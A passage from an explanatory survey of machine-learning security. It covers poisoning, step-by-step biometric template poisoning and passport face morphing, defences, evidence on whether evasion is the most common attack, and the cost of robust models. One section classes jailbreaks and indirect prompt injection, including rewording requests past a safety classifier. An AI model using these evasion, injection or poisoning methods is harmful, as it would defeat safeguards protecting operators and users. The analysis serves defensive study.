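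Damaging a language model's general quality takes more poison than the backdoor studies used. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as C · εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and a depends on the model's size and how long it has trained.

### Border cases in biometrics

Face and voice verification systems store new data about each user after the network's training ends. An attacker can tamper with this data, which is separate from both the network's training data and the sample presented at login.

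Some systems update a user's template after each successful login, so that it keeps up with ageing or a new beard. An attacker can use these updates to move the template step by step towards their own face. Suppose the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.8, or an angle of about 37°, and the system moves the template halfway towards each sample it accepts. The victim's template starts at 0°. The attacker's face is at 60° and scores only 0.5, so the attacker first submits two blends of the victim's face and their own.

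| Sample | Angle from the template | Score | Result | Template afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend at 36° | 36° | 0.81 | accepted | 18° |
| Blend at 54° | 36° | 0.81 | accepted | 36° |
| Attacker's own face at 60° | 24° | 0.91 | accepted | 48° |
| Victim's own face at 0° | 48° | 0.67 | rejected | 48° |

A real system would probably give each new sample less weight, and the victim's own logins would shift the template back, so the attacker would need more steps. Each blend is also a spoof at deployment, so it has to pass liveness detection. Researchers call this template poisoning because the lasting damage is to the stored template, although the network's weights never change. Biggio and Roli mention that their group has demonstrated poisoning attacks on biometric systems.

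Face morphing is an attack on enrolment. Two people merge their portraits into one picture that resembles both, and one of them submits it with a passport application. If their face vectors are 60° apart and the merged picture lies halfway between them, it is 30° from each and scores 0.87 against both. With a threshold of 0.8, two people could share a passport if their faces score at least 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28 against each other. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would raise this minimum to 0.62, so fewer pairs would qualify. A real merged photograph may not lie exactly halfway, which would make sharing harder.

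At the border, each person whose face was merged into the passport photograph shows a live, unaltered face. Liveness detection correctly accepts it, and the matcher correctly finds that it resembles the photograph. The attack is closer to poisoning than to evasion, even though nobody has tampered with the network's training, because the false data entered the system earlier and works for as long as the passport is valid. If software checks the photograph for signs of merging during the application, getting past that check is an evasion attack. A passport office can largely prevent morphing by taking the photograph itself.

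### Why neither set of defences covers the other

Defences against poisoning start with provenance, a record of where each training sample came from. If the 365 mislabelled messages all came from a few new accounts, the operator of the toy filter could find and remove them. Provenance doesn't help against a spammer who adds "agenda" to a message, because the filter learned that word's weight from genuine mail.

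Filtering removes suspicious samples before training. Biggio and Roli argue that poisoned samples must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, so a defender can treat them as outliers. Nelson and colleagues measured each email's effect directly by training small filters with and without it. They rejected the email if it made the filter misclassify noticeably more legitimate mail. This caught every email from the dictionary attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack because the damage would appear only on a future message that was not in the test set.

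It would presumably also miss the 50 messages containing "zxqv", which do no damage until somebody uses the word in spam. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. In the toy filter, for instance, "zxqv" and "agenda" both occur mainly in legitimate mail, and nobody could tell from the weights that an attacker put one of them there.

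Robust training limits how much any one training sample can influence the result. One method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models call a message spam and 30 call it legitimate. Each poisoned sample ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. With 19 poisoned samples, the vote would still be at least 51 to 49 for spam. This guarantee would not cover the 365 mislabelled messages. Nor does the method protect against evasion, since all 100 models may have learned from unpoisoned mail that "agenda" is a sign of a legitimate message.

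Model inspection examines the finished classifier. Some methods search for a small pattern that pushes almost any input into one category, which would suggest a backdoor trigger. The operator can then try to remove the backdoor by retraining the model or cutting out parts of it. Most of these methods assume a fixed trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues expect the methods to have trouble with newer triggers that vary with the input.

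Defences against evasion, in turn, can miss poisoning. If a training label is wrong, adversarial training teaches the classifier to repeat the mistake on nearby inputs, and a robustness certificate can then guarantee the same wrong answer for those inputs. Query monitoring looks for attackers searching for an input that fools the classifier, but the spammer who poisoned the toy filter no longer has to search. Liveness detection correctly accepts both people who share a morphed passport, because both are physically present.

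### Retraining on live data

An evasion attack can also poison a classifier that learns from the inputs it receives, because inputs that evade detection may enter the training data with the wrong label. Suppose the toy filter's operator treats every delivered message that nobody reports as legitimate and adds it to the training data. The spammer sends a few hundred messages disguised with "meeting" and "agenda", and they get through. If the recipients delete them without reporting them, the next training run counts "free" and "winner" as words from legitimate mail. The undisguised message may then get through as well.

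Vassilev and colleagues describe three real poisoning cases that depended on continuous model updates. In 2016, Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, less than a day after its release. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through. Attackers also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects and scans suspicious files, so that the family would be misclassified. Industrial plants face a similar risk when their attack detectors retrain on sensor data to keep up with normal wear. An attacker who slowly feeds in false readings can train the detector to classify an attack as normal.

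Altered files can be used for both evasion and poisoning in malware detection. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) adapted programs that disguise malware so that they instead altered harmless Windows files until a detector flagged them. Such a file causes a false alarm when sent to a working detector. When included in the training data, these files reduced the detector's performance more than disguised malware did.

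Retraining is also one of the main remedies for evasion, so an operator can't just stop doing it. The phishing company described earlier had analysts label the uncertain pages before using them for training, which is safer than letting the detector learn from its own decisions. An operator can also keep a fixed set of trusted examples and test each new version on it before deployment. This would reveal that a filter has started to block ordinary mail or deliver familiar spam, but it would miss a trigger that none of the examples contain.

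## Whether evasion is the most common attack in practice

Writers on machine-learning security often call evasion the most common attack, usually without citing a count. Whether they are right depends mostly on what they count as evasion. If they include every disguised spam message, repackaged virus and spoofed face, evasion probably far outnumbers poisoning. Under a narrower definition, limited to inputs that an algorithm computed to fool a model, there are too few known criminal cases to rank it at all.

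### Where the claim comes from

A widely read online encyclopedia article once described evasion as the most common type of attack. By November 2026, it no longer ranked the attacks and instead listed evasion among the most common, along with poisoning, model extraction and Byzantine attacks, in which some of the computers that jointly train a model send false updates.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) was one of the works cited for the older sentence. It demonstrates evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Biggio and colleagues justified the work by saying they saw good reason to expect carefully designed attacks on learning systems "in the near future".

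Their most relevant evidence is a short history of image spam. In 2006 spammers began sending their text as pictures, which text filters could not read. Filter designers added optical character recognition, and spammers responded by adding random noise to the pictures. The volume of image spam was massive in 2006 and 2007 and then fell. Biggio and colleagues consider the cause of the decline debatable, since filters had improved but pictures also required more of spammers' time and bandwidth than text. The episode shows that evasion has happened on a large scale, but not how common it is compared with poisoning.

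Qian, Su and colleagues (2019) write in *Orchestrating the Development Lifecycle of Machine Learning-Based IoT Applications* that evasion attacks "are becoming the most prevalent type of attack in machine learning", but they give no source. They may have meant that evasion was the most studied attack, since the same sentence mentions attention from academia and industry, and the attacks they go on to describe come from research papers.

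Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 52% considered evasion. But these papers are weak evidence of what criminals do. About 63% ran tests on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers have an obvious reason to evade a classifier.

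*TAD* (2022), which proposes a defence for network intrusion detectors, describes evasion attacks on these detectors as "more practical and therefore more widely used" than poisoning, but cites no source. Practicality makes an attack more likely, but only observed attacks would show that it is widely used. elShehaby and Matrawy also dispute the premise, since they consider most published evasion attacks on these detectors impractical.

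Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022) give a different ranking in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, a survey of deployment problems. They name poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as the three most common attacks reported in practice, and do not include evasion. Model stealing means copying a model by querying it, and model inversion means recovering parts of its training data.

Paleyes and colleagues offer no better evidence. The only attack by real adversaries they describe in detail is the one on Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. Their other examples are mostly research demonstrations. In one, poisoning 8% of a medical model's training data led to wrong doses for half the patients. In another, researchers used between 650 and 4,013 queries to copy models from commercial prediction services. Just before the list, Paleyes and colleagues cite a 2020 interview study by Kumar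 and colleagues, in which companies said which attacks worried them, so the list may reflect those worries as much as actual attacks.

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The prediction gave one figure for all three, so it would not have shown which was most common even if it had come true.

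### Why evasion might be expected to lead

Other arguments support the claim better than these citations do. Anyone who can submit an input can attempt evasion, whereas a poisoner needs access to the training data or process. Evasion also benefits the attacker sooner, because a spam message can make a sale on the day it gets through, while a poisoned sample has no effect until the operator retrains the model. Attackers usually lose little when an attempt fails, and the many people involved in spam, malware and fraud have a reason to keep trying.

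The first argument assumes that attackers can reach the input. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning and asked why particular attacks were or were not relevant to them. In 11 of the 49 answers explaining why evasion was irrelevant, participants said that attackers had no access to the data the model would classify. For poisoning, they gave lack of access as the reason in 14 of 51 answers. One participant's company used podcast audio stored with several distributors, so an attacker would have had to corrupt copies at more than one of them.

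These participants therefore cited lack of access almost as often for evasion as for poisoning. The comparison is rough, because five of the answers about evasion discussed training data, evidently because the participants had confused the two attacks. Even so, many companies use models only on data they collect themselves, and an outsider can't simply submit an input to those models.

An attacker may need more than access to the input. Eykholt and colleagues describe evasion as a middle stage of a real attack, which begins with reconnaissance to learn about the target. They argue that most published attacks skip the earlier stages. A spammer can skip much of the reconnaissance, because they can learn about the filter by sending messages and seeing what sells. An attacker trying to fool a company's internal fraud model may have to break into the network first.

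An attacker gains immediately from evasion only if the classifier's decision benefits them directly. Apruzzese and colleagues use the term "invisible" for systems whose ordinary users may not know whether the system acted, when, or why. For example, software that allocates network bandwidth may respond to a user's traffic without the user noticing. An attacker would struggle to tell whether they had evaded such a system. This matters less to bulk spammers, who can judge their success by counting sales.

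The consequences of a failed attack also vary. A sender loses almost nothing when a filter blocks an email, but a person who holds a mask up to an identity check leaves a recording behind and may make a stolen identity unusable. Poisoning can also take few resources if a website collects training data from the public.

Seven of the participants who considered evasion irrelevant doubted that an attacker would gain enough from it, and eight said the same about poisoning. Overall, the arguments are convincing for spam filters, malware scanners and identity checks, which are open to the public and which criminals must get past to make money. They are much weaker for the many models that rank sales leads or predict when a machine will need repair.

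### What practitioners have seen

Grosse and colleagues also asked whether participants had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four of the 139, or 17.3%, said yes. Their descriptions show how little of this was evasion or poisoning:

| What they described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
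| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

In one of the evasion cases, users of a recruitment system sent spam to improve their job search. In the other two, image-recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and the participants doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose. One of the poisoning reports contained only the claim that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

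Three cases of evasion and two of poisoning are too few to rank the attacks. If these five were a random sample of all such attacks, the 95% confidence interval for evasion's share would run from about 15% to 95%. Without the two vehicle errors, there would be one case of evasion and two of poisoning.

The sample also makes evasion harder to find. At least 56 participants worked for organisations that were only starting to develop models or were still moving them into production. Attackers cannot evade a classifier before it is in use, although they could already be poisoning its training data. Only 15 participants worked in IT security, where evasion is routine, and they rated it as significantly more relevant than the other participants did.

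The count of three evasion cases seems to have missed at least one. A participant had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam detection, then share the results so that others could get past it. This is evasion through a manual black-box search. It was not counted because the participant described it in an answer about membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.

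The ranking is clearer when people are asked which attacks they fear, and poisoning comes first. According to Grosse and colleagues, the 28 organisations studied by Kumar and colleagues were most concerned about poisoning. Grosse and colleagues found the same among their own participants. When asked about their most pressing security challenges, before the questionnaire had named any attack, seven participants mentioned poisoning, three mentioned evasion and one mentioned model stealing.

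However, a company can reasonably fear poisoning more than evasion even if poisoning is much rarer, because one poisoned model can make wrong decisions for months, while one evasion usually causes one wrong decision. Familiarity with the attacks may also affect which ones companies fear. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most people in the study by Kumar and colleagues did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning.

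### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of AI systems, contained more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". They concluded that few reported incidents involve the kinds of attack research papers usually describe.

These figures are a weak measure of how often evasion happens. A keyword search finds only reports that use the keyword, and a journalist may well describe fooling a face scan with a mask as fraud. Apruzzese and colleagues do not give a figure for "poisoning", so their search cannot be used to rank evasion and poisoning. The search also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which brought chatbots, and attacks on them, to a mass audience.

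Lists of case studies include more detail. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight supposedly real-world attacks. Most came from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The table sorts them by the usual definitions:

| Case | Type of attack | Who was responsible |
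|---|---|---|
| Malware disguised with harmless text to pass the Cylance scanner | Evasion | Outsiders who disclosed it to the company |
| Emails designed to pass Proofpoint's spam filter | Evasion | Outsiders who disclosed it to the company |
| Printed pattern on a hat to avoid face recognition | Evasion | Academic researchers |
| Sound played during speech to fool speaker verification | Evasion | Academic researchers |
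| Deepfakes used to defraud a Chinese tax office | Evasion | Criminals |
| Copying a translation service | Model stealing | Academic researchers |
| Bing copying Google's search results | Model stealing | Microsoft, which denied it |
| Face recognition data and code left exposed online | Data leak | Nobody is known to have exploited it |

Five of the eight cases are evasion attacks, but criminals carried out only one of them. In that case, they stole $77 million using deepfakes rather than a perturbation computed to fool a particular network. Most of the other cases show that an attack is possible, but not whether anyone would attempt it for profit.

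The table contains no poisoning attacks, partly because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort. That rule excluded Tay, probably the best-known poisoning case. A count that instead used the three real poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy and required a confirmed criminal or malicious attacker could put poisoning ahead of evasion by three to one.

The classification is also open to dispute. Raff and colleagues group the hat with poisoning and the speaker-verification sound with model stealing and inversion, although both attacks change only the input to a finished system. Under their grouping, evasion accounts for three of the eight cases instead of five.

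### What the counts miss

Evasion is so routine that hardly anyone reports it. People delete the spam that gets past a filter and never see the spam it catches. A search of one company's phishing logs found 100 evasive pages from a single month, while the AI Incident Database had 2 results for "evasion" in its entire history.

Poisoning is harder to notice because a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test, and an operator who sees a drop in accuracy may blame a change in the data. One participant surveyed by Grosse and colleagues described a case in which a badly configured filter caused what looked like poisoning. One very common family of malware had distorted a model and made it worse than its predecessor. The opposite mistake, taking a real attack for a fault, seems at least as likely.

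Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 evasion attacks happen in a year and 1 in 5,000 is recorded in a database. Suppose also that 20 poisoning attacks happen and 1 in 10 is recorded. The database will contain two of each, even though evasion was 500 times as common. If poisoning attacks were also recorded at a rate of 1 in 5,000, two reports would represent 10,000 attacks, as many as evasion. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so a small difference between reported totals is almost no evidence of which type is more common.

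The ranking could also change with the unit of counting, even if the definition of evasion stays the same. The wave of fraud against ID.me in 2020 could count as one incident or as more than 80,000 attempts. The campaign to poison Gmail's filter was one attack but involved millions of emails. By number of inputs, the poisoning campaign was larger than the whole wave of face spoofs.

### Broad and narrow evasion

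In the broad sense, evasion includes any input changed to get past a trained classifier, whether by guesswork, experience or calculation. Examples include a phisher blurring a logo and someone holding a stolen photo up to a camera. In the narrow sense, evasion includes only adversarial examples computed by an algorithm. Most research is about the narrow kind, but most attacks in practice probably fit only the broad definition, so a writer can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

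Malware packing, which compresses or scrambles a program so that a scanner cannot easily read its contents, shows the difference. Raff and colleagues mention packing as an easier alternative to an adversarial attack, and therefore as a reason to expect few adversarial attacks. Under the broad definition, packing a file to get past a trained detector is itself an evasion attack, so the same fact becomes evidence that evasion is common.

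The broad definition would overstate the total because it counts every dodged filter as an attack on machine learning. Packing also defeats scanners that only look for known byte sequences and don't learn from data. Image spam first succeeded against filters that had no text to examine. Many security products combine trained classifiers with hand-written rules, and an outsider often cannot tell which of them an attacker got past.

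There are also borderline cases in which the classifier makes no mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that shrinks an image before classification. The attacker prepares a large picture that turns into a different picture when the software shrinks it. The classifier labels the small picture correctly, but the system gives the wrong answer for the large one. This counts as evasion of the system, but arguably not of the classifier.

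If evasion is defined broadly, poisoning should be too. Fake product reviews, purchased clicks and false "not spam" reports are produced in large numbers, and all of them can end up as training data. Most are meant to influence customers or rankings directly, so they count as poisoning only if the definition doesn't require the attacker to intend an effect on training. Under that definition, poisoning could also be very common. Evasion would probably still be more common, because spam and phishing alone produce enormous numbers of disguised inputs, but the margin would be smaller than if only evasion were defined broadly.

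### Where prompt attacks belong

NIST's taxonomy treats prompt attacks separately from evasion. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the restrictions on a model's answers, is classed as a direct prompting attack because the attacker is the person using the system. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a web page, email or document that the model later processes for another user.

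Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections resemble evasion in that the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. They differ mainly in the output. Evasion makes a classifier assign the wrong category from a fixed set, whereas a chatbot produces text or takes actions. A jailbroken chatbot may answer a question accurately when its developer wanted it to refuse. In an indirect injection, the model follows instructions in material that it should have treated only as information.

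Evasion and jailbreaking can also occur together. Many chatbot services use a separate classifier to block harmful requests before they reach the model. A user who rewords a request until that classifier lets it through has carried out an evasion attack in the ordinary sense, even if the jailbreak then fails because the chatbot refuses the request.

If all prompt attacks count as evasion, then evasion is probably far more common than poisoning, because anyone with an account can try a jailbreak in a few seconds. Counting them would also change which evasion attacks appear in incident databases, since people who succeed with a jailbreak often post a screenshot, while spammers benefit from keeping a working trick secret. If prompt attacks are a separate category, reports of them could well outnumber reports of evasion attacks on classifiers, even if disguised spam is far more common.

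### Whether most businesses need to worry

An attack can be the most common of its kind and still be rare. Raff and colleagues argue that attacks on machine learning are "less probable in most business contexts" and that most companies have no immediate need for models trained to resist them. They rate how likely each type of attack is against an average company:

| Attack | Attacker has only query access | Attacker has partial knowledge | Attacker has full knowledge |
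|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | about zero | about zero | about zero |
| Model stealing and inversion | low | low | about zero |
| Evasion | low | medium | about zero |

Evasion ranks highest in the table, but Raff and colleagues say they inferred the values from the scenarios and their own judgement, so the table is informed opinion and adds nothing to the counts. They reason that an attacker attempting evasion only needs to be able to submit inputs and see the results, while a company can largely prevent poisoning by checking where its data comes from and returning to an older version if necessary.

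They rate attacks with full knowledge as improbable because someone who has stolen the model and its data has usually broken into the company already and can do damage more easily in other ways. For instance, an intruder in a hospital's network who wanted a healthy patient to appear to have cancer could edit the medical record instead of computing a perturbation for the scan.

This reasoning does not work for models that companies distribute, such as Gmail's file-type classifier and Chrome's phishing classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps that used machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Raff and colleagues accept this point for software that customers can take apart, and list such software among the cases where robust models are most useful.

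The frequency of attacks matters because robust models make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then do equally well when

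z = p · A

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, before counting the extra cost of training it.

Equal costs are unrealistic, as Raff and colleagues point out. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their assumptions give

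(1 − p) · z = k · p · (A − z)

If the robust model loses 5 points of accuracy and the other numbers stay the same, it breaks even when k is 0.99 × 0.05/(0.01 × 0.90) = 5.5. A bank could easily lose more than 5.5 times as much to a fraudster as to an ordinary mistake, so even a 1% attack rate can justify a robust model. A company that sorts its own warehouse photos would probably never reach the break-even point.

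Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect the risk to grow, because as companies fix their ordinary security problems, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way to attack them.

Practitioners seem to share the view that most companies face a low risk. About half of those surveyed by Grosse and colleagues rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months low or very low, and 17.2% rated it high or very high. Participants were guessing about their own organisations, and many knew little about such attacks.

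Raff and colleagues recommend that operators have people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, which puts a probable upper limit on p. If reviewers examine 3,000 random decisions and find no attacks, p is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise an attack. That is reasonable for spam, but an injected recording of the real account holder would probably look genuine to them too.
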